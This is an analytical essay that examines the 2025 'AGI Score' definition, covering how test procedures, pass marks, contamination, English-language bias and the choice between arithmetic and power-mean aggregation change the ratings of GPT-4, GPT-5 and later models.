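*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested GPT-5 and nine other models on Raven's matrices, card sorting and a search task for spatial working memory. More models reached the human range on card sorting than on either of the other tests. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) had already reported human-level card sorting by models that accept images. But *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that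 every model it tested performed well below people. Those models didn't become more accurate as they saw more of a new rule, and they kept returning to the old one.

Both the models and the procedures differed across these studies. Haznitrama and colleagues gave each model a full record of its earlier moves and changed the rule after five correct cards in a row. Hendrycks and colleagues used GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the product sets how much the model reasons before answering. Any of these differences could change the number of errors. GPT-5's zero may be accurate for the set-up in which it was tested, but treating it as a stable fact about the model would be risky.

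How strict a limit on total errors is also depends on the length of the test. Suppose a player reasons perfectly from the feedback but can't foresee when the rule will change, and every card tests just one rule. The easier version that Haznitrama and colleagues used has three possible rules and six rounds. On average, this player makes one error finding the first rule and 1.5 in each later round, because one error reveals that the rule has changed and there is then an even chance of picking the wrong one of the two that remain. The total is 8.5 errors. The harder version has four rules and eight rounds, and the average rises to 15.5. On that version, even this player would break the limit of fewer than 15 errors about two times in three. The limit makes sense only for the version of the test that Hendrycks and colleagues link to.

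The Raven's results are more worrying, because a change in how the models answered was enough to change their ratings. Haznitrama and colleagues generated 200 puzzles made of letters and other symbols. They asked models either to choose from eight answers or to write out their own. Nine people tried each format and averaged 43.0% and 44.4%, with standard deviations of 16.7 and 18.3 points. If human scores follow a bell curve, those figures are enough to turn a model's accuracy into a percentile and then into points under the 2025 definition:

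| Model | Choosing from eight answers | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.0%, 74th percentile, 1 point | 60.5%, 81st percentile, 1 point |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0%, 78th percentile, 1 point | 38.5%, 37th percentile, 0 points |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0%, 94th percentile, 2 points | 55.5%, 73rd percentile, 1 point |

Claude and Grok each lose a point when they have to write the answer, and GPT-5 goes from last of the three to first. Nine people are far too few to estimate a 90th percentile, so the points are only an illustration. The researchers also switched off reasoning for Claude and Grok in this test because it used up the models' output limits. Still, the 2025 definition doesn't specify an answer format for Raven's matrices, so two graders could easily choose different ones.

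The same experiment shows why a verbal version needs its own human norms. People average 81.4% on the picture puzzles that Haznitrama and colleagues used, nearly twice their score on the symbolic ones, while the models did better with text. A grader who compared a model's score on the verbal version with the scores of people who saw pictures could therefore get the model's percentile badly wrong.

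Repeating an identical test can change the result too. On an easy, picture-only version of the spatial search task, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. With that much variation, a grader learns very little from one run. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, complains that under the 2025 definition "systems are tested once and scored". The definition would be better if it specified the number of runs and how to combine their results.

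### What a pass mark hides

LogiQA puzzles have four possible answers, so a system that guesses gets about 25% right. If a system improves from 25% to 85%, its rating for deduction stays at zero, even though it has made most of the possible progress. At 86% its rating rises to the full two points, and further improvement doesn't change it.

Hallucination has the sharpest scoring cutoff. Cutting the rate from 40% to 6% would make a model far more useful but earn it no points, while cutting it from 5.1% to 4.9% would earn four points for a difference no user would notice. To earn the two points for visual reasoning, a system must score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, including ClockBench, which tests reading the hands of a clock. A system that scored 95% on the other four and 79% on ClockBench would get neither point.

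These all-or-nothing pass marks can exaggerate progress as well as hide it. A system just below the marks for deduction, theory of mind, planning and adaptation gets none of the six points for those parts, while a system just above them gets all six, though the two may be nearly indistinguishable in use. The rise in on-the-spot reasoning from 0 points for GPT-4 to 7 for GPT-5 was probably a large improvement, but we can't tell from the points how large. Hendrycks and colleagues describe GPT-4's reasoning as "negligible", but missed pass marks aren't enough to establish that.

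A sliding scale would avoid this. If credit for deduction rose evenly from guessing (25%) to the human level (86%), a system that scored 55.5% would get one point out of two. The argument for pass marks is that the definition concerns whether a system can do each thing about as well as an educated adult. With partial credit, a system that does everything half as well as a person might get a respectable total without being competent at anything. I think the simplest fix is to keep the pass marks and publish the underlying results next to the points, so that readers can see which ratings were close.

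### How far two graders might differ

Nobody appears to have published an independent regrading of all ten domains. As of August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition listed only their own ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-5. The closest thing to a reliability check is an accidental inconsistency in one version of the paper. The summary table gives GPT-5 five points for working memory, but the table for that domain gives it four, so its total appears as both 58% and 57%.

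Of the 100 points, 51 have no numerical pass mark. If two graders disagreed about a tenth of these, always in the same direction, their totals would differ by about five points. Using different denominators for hallucination could add four more, and disagreeing over the fifth perception task could add another two. As a rough estimate, then, two careful graders could plausibly differ by five to ten points. That is small compared with the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but it could easily exceed the difference between two models released a few months apart.

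*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* traces this kind of disagreement to definitions of AGI that tend not to state "which humans, at which tasks, under what conditions of access and effort". The 2025 definition is fairly explicit about the tasks but much less so about effort, such as how long a model may reason, how many attempts it gets and what harness it runs in. Graders could remove much of the uncertainty by reporting these settings and publishing the system's answers so that someone else could re-mark them.

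### Pass marks on old benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so no later model can score higher in either domain. The mathematics score is based partly on GSM8K and MATH, a set of school competition problems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has sections on two harder mathematics benchmarks, FrontierMath and MathArena, but none on GSM8K or MATH.

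Saturation isn't necessarily a fault in a definition of human-level ability, because once a system does algebra as well as an educated adult, further progress in algebra has no bearing on whether it qualifies as AGI. But errors in the benchmark become a problem when the required score is very close to the maximum. If 3% of the official answers to SimpleQA were wrong, for example, a system that always answered correctly would appear to hallucinate 3% of the time and would have only two percentage points to spare before losing all four points.

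Replacing an old benchmark causes a different problem, because the pass marks were set for the old tests. The task descriptions let graders switch to better tests, but 90% on an easy benchmark may correspond to 60% on a hard one, so graders would have to choose new marks themselves. If they chose strict ones, a later model could score lower than GPT-5 in mathematics despite being better at it. That would bring back the shifting criteria that the definition was supposed to end. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recommends checking who has the authority to certify a result and revise a threshold. In practice, the 2025 definition lets any grader do both. Using a dated list of tests and marks, and replacing it only as a whole, would at least keep scores from the same period comparable.

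### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or close copies of them, so the model can give the right answer from memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI companies sometimes raise their results by training on such material, and they attach "memorization and robustness checks" to many of the sufficient pass marks. Their remedy is to rephrase the questions or use similar new ones.

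In one GSM8K problem, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones, then buys six bags of nine blue pens and two bags of six red ones, for a total of 98. To check for memorisation, a grader could change the starting numbers to 31 and 12, and the purchases to five bags of eight and three bags of seven. The answer is now 104, but a model that has memorised the original may still give 98. If a model's accuracy falls sharply across many such rewrites, its original score was too high.

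Hendrycks and colleagues don't specify how far accuracy must drop before a system loses its points, though. Small drops are hard to interpret because, on 200 rewritten questions, a system whose true accuracy is 95% will often score a percentage point or two higher or lower by chance. Rewriting the questions also won't reveal whether a model has trained on thousands of puzzles of the same type. Such a model may solve new examples well, but a test like Raven's matrices is supposed to measure how someone handles an unfamiliar problem.

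Keeping questions secret is safer, and Hendrycks and colleagues do this with their Raven's sets. But outsiders then can't repeat the test behind four of the 100 points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone can grade a system. The questions may not stay secret either, since testing a commercial model usually means sending them to the company that runs it. The paper's example items are already public, so a future model may well answer correctly that Napoleon never campaigned in South Africa because its training data included the appendix on hallucination.

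Haznitrama and colleagues offer a promising alternative for Raven's matrices. Their program generates new symbolic puzzles and stores the rules behind each one, so it can check free-form answers automatically. Other researchers can produce fresh puzzles of the same kind without sharing a fixed set, which makes memorising particular answers useless. A company could still train on the program's output, and the approach would be much harder to apply to history or theory of mind.

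### English and American content

The cap on credit limits how much the American exams affect the knowledge ratings. A system can earn both history points with European and world history, without any knowledge of the United States. The popular culture questions offer no such alternative. In one item, the grader plays the opening of "White Christmas" and stops before the last word of the line. In another, the system has to judge whether most people "in the country" have heard a certain piece of music, without being told which country. The film questions use *Star Wars*, *Wicked* and *Avengers: Infinity War*. A well-educated adult in Lagos or São Paulo might miss several of these without being any less able.

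The reliance on English is a larger problem. Three points are explicitly for English usage, and the speech recognition marks come from English audiobooks. A grader could translate the trip-planning puzzle into Hindi without changing its difficulty much, but translation won't work for counting the letter r in "raspberry", listing English palindromes or finding rhymes for "tone". Those tasks need new items and new human norms in each language, because rhymes and palindromes are easier to find in some languages than in others. Hendrycks and colleagues leave this adaptation to future research.

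This kind of bias usually makes a person's score too low, but it can make a language model's score too high, because developers train most leading models on a lot of English text. A model that reasons well in English and poorly in Yoruba can get the same AGI Score as one that reasons equally well in both.

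## The percentages reported for frontier models

Hendrycks and colleagues rated two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025. Each domain is worth ten points, and a model's percentage is the sum of its points.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Mathematical ability | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
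| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** | **43** |

The 58% in the first posted version of the paper came from a fifth point for working memory in the summary table.

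GPT-5 answered the questions in "Auto" mode, with no fixed amount of reasoning. The mode affects the total score because thinking time counts against the model on the speed tasks. Longer reasoning might earn points on puzzles but lose them on reaction times. A grader who used a slow setting for the puzzles and a fast one for the reaction times would combine the best results of two different systems.

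### Where the 30 points came from

At least 12 of the 30 points by which GPT-5 outscored GPT-4 came from tasks involving images or sound. Hendrycks and colleagues rated GPT-4 as unable to process either, so it got no points for vision or hearing. GPT-5 got ten points in those two domains, mostly for transcribing speech, producing natural-sounding speech, and recognising and generating images. It also gained two points in working memory for tasks with images or more than one kind of input. Both models had full marks for working memory in text.

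Most of the other 18 points were for things a model can do in text. Mathematics rose by six points, with two each for geometry and calculus and one each for algebra and probability. Reading and writing rose by four. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's losses there to its small context window, its imprecise working memory and its trouble with the letters inside words. Language models process text in chunks that are often several letters long, which makes letters hard to count. On-the-spot reasoning rose by seven, the largest gain of any domain, but Khoja and Hiscott don't include it among GPT-5's main improvements, which they list as image support, audio support, a larger context window and mathematics.

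Hendrycks and colleagues describe GPT-4 and GPT-5 as "jagged", meaning strong where training data is plentiful and weak in more basic abilities such as memory. The ratings fit that description. In knowledge, literacy and mathematics combined, GPT-4 scored 18 of 30 points and GPT-5 scored 29. In the other seven domains, GPT-4 scored 9 of 70 points and GPT-5 scored 28. Most of the gain came from those seven domains, but the gap between the two groups still widened from 47 percentage points to 57. Two models from one company are too few to show whether this is a general trend.

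A model can improve a lot without reaching a pass mark, so the lack of gain in three domains does not necessarily mean a lack of progress. Hallucination is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, the hallucination test in the 2025 definition. The older model, o4-mini, gave wrong answers to 75% of the questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26%, mainly because it declined to answer about half of the questions. Its share of right answers was slightly lower, at 22% against 24%. Most users would prefer no answer to a wrong one, but both models' error rates are far above the required 5%, so neither would get any of the four points. Khoja and Hiscott put the rate for GPT-5 itself at more than 30%.

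On speed, both models got their three points for reading, writing and arithmetic. GPT-4 failed most of the other seven tasks because it couldn't see or hear, whereas GPT-5 could do both but was too slow. GPT-5 had therefore improved even though its speed score was the same. Long-term memory storage is the only area where an unchanged score probably means that little had improved, since neither model could carry what it learned in one session into the next.

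### What a percentage of AGI means

The AGI Score counts the points a system has earned, not how hard the remaining ones are to get, so a score of 57% doesn't necessarily mean that a system is a little over halfway to AGI. That reading is natural because a score of 100% signifies AGI in the 2025 definition, and Khoja and Hiscott encourage it with the subtitle of their essay, which describes us as "already halfway to AGI".

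Points of equal value can differ greatly in difficulty. A system earns one point for solving competition algebra problems and one for reacting quickly on tasks like saying "hello" when asked. Khoja and Hiscott think that earning the missing points for hearing mostly requires more attention from the large AI companies, while earning those for long-term memory storage requires a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models. Because points differ in difficulty, GPT-5's score doesn't mean that it is about twice as intelligent as GPT-4.

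Extrapolating from these scores gives an unreliable date for reaching 100%. The 30-point gain took 29 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to August 2025. At that rate, the missing 43 points would take about three and a half more years, and a model would score 100% in early 2029. But two scores can't show whether progress is linear, and some of the gains can't be repeated. Developers can add sight and hearing to a text model only once, and knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which supplied 11 of the 30 points, can add only one more.

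Khoja's forecast is close to that date, but it rests on a judgement about each domain. In October 2025 he gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, published with a copy of Khoja and Hiscott's essay, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast, though he gave no new score. The forecast depends heavily on long-term memory storage, which is worth 10% of the score. A system with full marks in every other domain would still need more than half of the storage points to pass 95%. Hendrycks and colleagues forecast only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

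The AGI Score also doesn't measure progress beyond the human level. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One of its internal models had found the proof, but that model couldn't be rated higher in mathematics than GPT-5, which already had the maximum ten points.

A score of 57% doesn't mean that a system can do 57% of human tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation. If each task needed three abilities chosen at random, a system with 57% of all abilities could do only about 19% of the tasks (0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57). Real work doesn't draw on abilities at random, though. Analysing data and writing reports relies mainly on literacy, mathematics and reasoning, where GPT-5 had 27 of 30 points, but remembering clients from month to month requires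 long-term memory storage, where it had none. Two systems with the same total could therefore do very different shares of useful work.

A score from 0 to 100 means little unless readers know what 0 and 100 stand for. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives GPT-4 a "G-score" of 58, almost the same as GPT-5's AGI Score, but the similarity is a coincidence. The G-score combines five benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, weighted to capture as much of the variation among 19 models as possible. The weakest of those models, Llama 2 70B Chat, defines 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, defines 100. Adding a much better model and rescaling would lower GPT-4's score, even though GPT-4 hadn't changed. The AGI Score at least has a fixed upper end, though few people would reach it.

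### Models released since GPT-5

There appears to be no published AGI Score for any model newer than GPT-5, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. Results on individual benchmarks are relevant to some of GPT-5's ratings, but they cover too few of the tasks to support a new total.

GPT-5's zero for adaptation, a part worth one point, looks the most outdated. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this part to ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% or 99.9% on it depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A grader would still have to give Astra the card-sorting test that the definition specifies, but a model that can discover the aim of an unfamiliar game would probably notice that a sorting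 rule had changed.

GPT-5 also missed two of the four points for induction. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports that a later model, GPT-5.5, scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles. That is good evidence of inductive reasoning, but testers usually give language models these puzzles as grids of numbers, and half of the induction points are for puzzles presented as pictures. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's matrices when given a description in words instead of an image. They also cite an engineer who enlarged ARC puzzles without changing the logic and found that models scored much lower. They suspect that the models' remaining weakness is in seeing the puzzle rather than reasoning about it.

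Visual reasoning probably still deserved a zero in early 2026. Its two points require, among other things, a score above 80% on ClockBench, the clock-reading test. In 2025 people averaged 89.1% and GPT-5 scored 8.4%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 13.3%. Stanford HAI reports a top score of about 50% by the spring of 2026, which is still too low to earn the points.

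The evidence on hallucination is less direct because the newer results come from a different test. *AA-Omniscience* consists of technical questions, and its score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 54% right and had the highest overall score at the time, 13, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. So it must have got about 41% wrong. These questions may be harder than SimpleQA's, but a model that so often answers wrongly instead of refusing seems unlikely to keep its errors on SimpleQA below 5%. Khoja and Hiscott also found that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less than OpenAI's in 2025, so a low rating for GPT-5 is weak evidence of how a Claude model would have scored.

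A grader of the newer systems would also have to decide what counts as part of a system. GPT-5 got two of the three points for generating images and video, and the missing one was presumably for video. Companies often use a separate model to make videos, and it's unclear whether a chatbot that can call on such a model should get the point. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that lets the model keep notes when its context window fills up and search what came before. It's similarly unclear whether this counts as long-term memory storage, and the decision could change a total by up to ten points, more than all the other updates above combined.

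There is little evidence on many of the missing points, because developers publish results for coding, mathematics and office work much more readily than for humming along to a rhythm or redrawing a diagram two days after seeing it. A new total won't be meaningful until someone runs those tests.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing but suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Brockman went further in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived."

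Neither man said which definition he was using. OpenAI's announcement listed three benchmarks on which Astra scored at or near the maximum: FrontierMath Tier 4 (98%), ARC-AGI-3 (99.9%) and ExploitBench (100%), which tests hacking. These results are remarkable, but they would barely change an AGI Score. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, the 2025 definition has no tasks on hacking, and ARC-AGI-3 most closely matches adaptation, which is worth only one point. Anyone who accepts the 2025 definition would want different evidence, such as whether Astra can name a stranger's hobby 48 hours after an introduction, in a new session and without looking it up.

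The most systematic response was the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from a research society with its own conference and journal. It compares Astra's results with tests of general intelligence proposed since 1950. These include Alan Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. For both of these, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. The society notes that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the relevant abilities, and that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It also keeps Astra's abilities separate from those of the stronger internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Brockman and Huang were talking about one model, and the combined abilities of a company's models don't show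 that any one of them is general.

Researchers disagreed about what would count as generality, so more test results alone would not have settled the matter. Musser interviewed three of them in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, even if they did many of them badly. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, doesn't think today's models are general. He expects a truly intelligent system to learn from much less text than a person reads. Ben Goertzel, who also did early AGI work, had used Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster.

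The AGI Score doesn't fit any of these three views. It requires a fixed level of skill, which Agüera y Arcas would not, and it ignores how much training data a system used, which matters a great deal to Bach. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

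Although Gary Marcus was one of the 2025 definition's 33 authors, he did not cite it when he replied to Huang's post a few hours later. He said that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, had drawn up for a bet. They had agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than human-level ability.

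The complaint has some merit, because less than a year earlier Marcus had put his name to a definition meant to stop the criteria from shifting. But using it would have given Huang no more support, since nobody had shown that Astra could score 100%. Forrester, a consultancy, used criteria it had published in August 2025 (learning new skills, collaborating and building tools) to conclude that AGI was here but "just barely competent". It accepted learning that lasted for only one session. Under the 2025 definition that Marcus had backed, a system that forgets everything between sessions gets no points for storage and can't score more than 90%.

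## Combining the ratings into one number

The AGI Score adds up ten ratings with the same maximum, so it is equivalent to an ordinary average. This is compensatory aggregation, in which a high rating can make up for a low one. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero in long-term memory storage count the same as half marks in both. Under non-compensatory aggregation, a very low rating keeps the total low however high the others are. Because GPT-5's ten published ratings are uneven, they can give a total of 57%, 23% or 0%, depending on the rule.

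### Equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally "to prioritize breadth". Another argument for equal weights, which they don't make, is that nobody knows which abilities matter most in machines, so nobody can yet justify unequal weights.

GPT-5's total doesn't depend much on the weights. Doubling the weight of any one domain would result in a total between 52% (for storage) and 61% (for literacy or mathematics).

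Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that domains with equal weights can still have unequal influence on how systems compare when scores vary more in some domains than in others. Storage, for example, contributed nothing to the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because both models scored zero on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total "could be misleading". They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on storage, which would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They also compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its horsepower. Khoja and Hiscott similarly write that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". These are arguments for a non-compensatory rule, so it is odd that both pieces report a sum.

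### Means that penalise weak domains

Fares Fourati proposes an alternative in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He replaces the ordinary average with a power mean, which has an adjustable exponent p. For ten ratings x₁ to x₁₀ on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula is:

M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

This means raising each rating to the power p, averaging the results, and then raising the average to the power 1/p. The lower p is, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. The table compares two imaginary systems with two abilities each.

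| Exponent p | Name of the mean | Ratings of 50% and 50% | Ratings of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic (the ordinary average) | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | Geometric | 50% | 30% |
| −1 | Harmonic | 50% | 18% |
| Towards minus infinity | Minimum | 50% | 10% |

With p = −1, the formula averages the reciprocals of the ratings. The reciprocal of 0.9 is about 1.1 and that of 0.1 is 10, so the weak ability dominates the average. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which for ten ratings is the tenth root of their product.

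Fourati considers the minimum too insensitive because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. The minimum would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero. He calculates the power mean for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On a graph of the mean against p, this average is the area under the curve divided by the width of the range. The system with ratings of 90% and 10% gets 31.5%.

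By this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. Fourati used the version of GPT-5's ratings with an extra point for working memory. With the current ratings, which add up to 57%, GPT-5 scores about 23%.

Averaging over many exponents still requires an arbitrary choice of range. Because of the zero in storage, GPT-5's mean is close to zero for most negative exponents. A range from 0 to 1 would have given GPT-5 about 45%, roughly twice its score with the negative exponents included, and a range from −2 to 1 would have given it about 16%.

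The rule for combining ratings matters much less near the top of the scale, so the dispute over it is about how to describe systems that are still far from the target. Every power mean gives 100% if all the ratings are 100% and less if any of them falls short, so the exponent can't affect whether a system meets the 2025 definition in full. A system with 50% in one domain and 100% in the other nine gets 95% from the arithmetic mean, 93% from the geometric and 91% from the harmonic.

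### What to do with a zero

The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of 0.000001, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. GPT-5's nine nonzero ratings are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, and their product is about 0.00726. Multiplying this by the floor and taking the tenth root gives 0.153, or about 15%.

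The combined number depends heavily on the floor. The first three rows of this table use different floors for the same system, and the last two show what the number would be if GPT-5 earned one or three points for storage.

| Storage rating used | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 31% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 39% | 36% |
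| 0.1 (one point) | 58% | 49% | 48% |
| 0.3 (three points) | 60% | 54% | 54% |

The 2025 definition offers no basis for choosing a floor, because a system with no ability and one that narrowly misses every pass mark both get a zero, even though they call for different floors.

The geometric mean also depends on the units of the ratings. Fourati's formula uses a scale from 0 to 100, where a floor of 0.000001 is a hundred times smaller relative to full marks than it is on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5's geometric mean would then be about 10%. He reports 16% for the version with the extra point, which matches the same floor on the 0 to 1 scale.

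Fourati also tries raising GPT-5's storage rating from 0 to 30%, and finds that a modest improvement in the weakest ability produces a disproportionate gain in his measure. With the current ratings, the area under the curve rises from 23% to 54%, while the ordinary average rises by three percentage points. But much of the increase in area comes from no longer having a zero, since a storage rating of just 1% would already bring it to 36%. The geometric mean gains 39 percentage points when storage rises from 0 to 30%, and only another seven when storage rises from 30% to 100%.

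This makes the geometric mean very sensitive to a single disputed rating. If a grader decided that searchable notes deserved one point for storage, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise by about 33 percentage points. One more point in any other domain would add less than half a percentage point.

The result also depends on how the taxonomy divides abilities into domains. If the 2025 definition had combined long-term storage and retrieval into one domain, as older versions of CHC theory did, GPT-5 would have scored 4 of 20 points, or 20%, in that domain, and no domain would have a zero. Its ordinary average over the nine domains would be 61% instead of 57%, and its geometric mean would be 54% instead of 15%. Psychologists still disagree about how many broad abilities there are, so it's a serious problem for a measure to depend this heavily on the number.

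The same problem arises inside the domains, since each domain rating is also a sum. Fourati recalculates these ratings with geometric means and finds that GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning falls to 19% if the parts keep their weights, or 5% if they count equally. He concludes that even 24% overall is an upper bound. But geometric means penalise low ratings heavily, so they also magnify any errors in them. The fall in reasoning comes mostly from the zero for adaptation, which is worth only one point and is one of GPT-5's least certain ratings.

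### Seventeen benchmarks

Fourati also applied his measure to 17 benchmarks from Google DeepMind's evaluation report for Gemini 3 Pro, to show that it doesn't depend on CHC theory. They cover science, mathematics, coding, tool use, charts and long documents, among other things. Gemini 3 Pro came out highest, with an area under the curve of 67%. None of the four models scored zero on any benchmark, so the floor had no effect. These are the means of the published scores:

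| Model | Lowest score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.4% | 71.9% | 67% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.0% | 58.2% | 40% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 56.5% | 42% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.5% | 55.2% | 36% | 7% |

GPT-5.1 has a higher average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a lower geometric mean, mainly because of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% on it and Claude scored 36.2%. The ordinary average hides this weakness, which matters because a model that can't make sense of a screen will struggle with a lot of office work, however good it is at science.

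However, all four models score lowest on MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems. Leaving out this benchmark would raise GPT-5.1's geometric mean from 40% to 50%. Most well-educated adults would probably solve none of these problems, which would drastically lower their geometric mean too.

The weakest-link argument therefore works only if a general intelligence needs every item on the list. Fourati acknowledges that a benchmark suite can't measure progress towards AGI if it leaves out essential abilities such as continual learning. Including inessential abilities is as much of a problem for his measure, because failing any one of them can ruin the total.

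### The match with ARC-AGI-2

Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with two difficult benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%, both much closer to the model's 24% on his measure than to 58%. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, GPT-4 scored about 6%, close to the 7% it scored on his measure.

This is weak evidence. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that the first two versions of its test measured "passive fluid intelligence". That corresponds to part of one domain in the 2025 definition, and there is no reason for an average that also covers hearing, speed and general knowledge to equal it. Fourati also uses a different benchmark for each model, and with so many benchmarks available, at least one was likely to give a similar number.

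A percentage on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't have a clear human equivalent either. *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a LessWrong post, argues that the appropriate human score is about 53%, not the 100% on the leaderboard. It adds that test-takers had a 90-minute limit rather than a set number of puzzles, which gave them a reason to skip hard ones. Against that baseline, GPT-5's two scores would be 34% and 19% of the human level. Fourati's 24% lies between these, but so does the 31% from the geometric mean with a floor of 0.001.

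Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen sharply. In December 2025 ARC Prize listed 37.6% as the best verified result for a commercial model. A year later, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that four teams in the organisation's annual contest had passed 85%, with a top score of 91.25%. ARC Prize describes contest entries as purpose-built for its puzzles. Such a program would presumably earn few points for history or speech recognition, so it could score high on ARC-AGI-2 while having very little generality.

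### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The better arguments for Fourati's approach don't depend on that match. One is that human abilities rely on each other. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs durable storage. Fourati concludes from this that a measure of general intelligence should require balance across abilities.

Human intelligence tests let strengths compensate for weaknesses, though. In the WJ V's overall score, for example, a strong vocabulary can make up for a weak memory. If compensation makes the AGI Score invalid, the same should be true of IQ scores.

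IQ also combines several abilities into one number, but people's abilities are much more even than GPT-5's. If two abilities correlate at 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the gap between a person's two scores also has a standard deviation of 15 points, so only about one person in 370 has a gap of 45 points or more. An average therefore loses fairly little information about most people. It loses much more about GPT-5, which has full marks in two domains and zero in another. A low score on a human memory test also usually means remembering less than other people, while GPT-5 kept nothing between sessions.

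How much a weakness should count depends on how often tasks need the weak ability. Suppose, for illustration, that each rating is the chance of succeeding at that domain's part of a task, and that these chances are independent. If every task needed only one domain, chosen at random, GPT-5 would succeed at 57% of tasks, the same as its ordinary average. If every task needed two different domains, also chosen at random, it would succeed at 31%. If every task needed all ten, it would always fail.

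Real tasks don't draw on domains at random, but unlike the geometric mean, this approach penalises unevenness without needing a floor. Raising storage from 0 to 30% would increase the two-domain figure from 31% to 35%, which seems more sensible than the geometric mean's increase from 15% to 54%.

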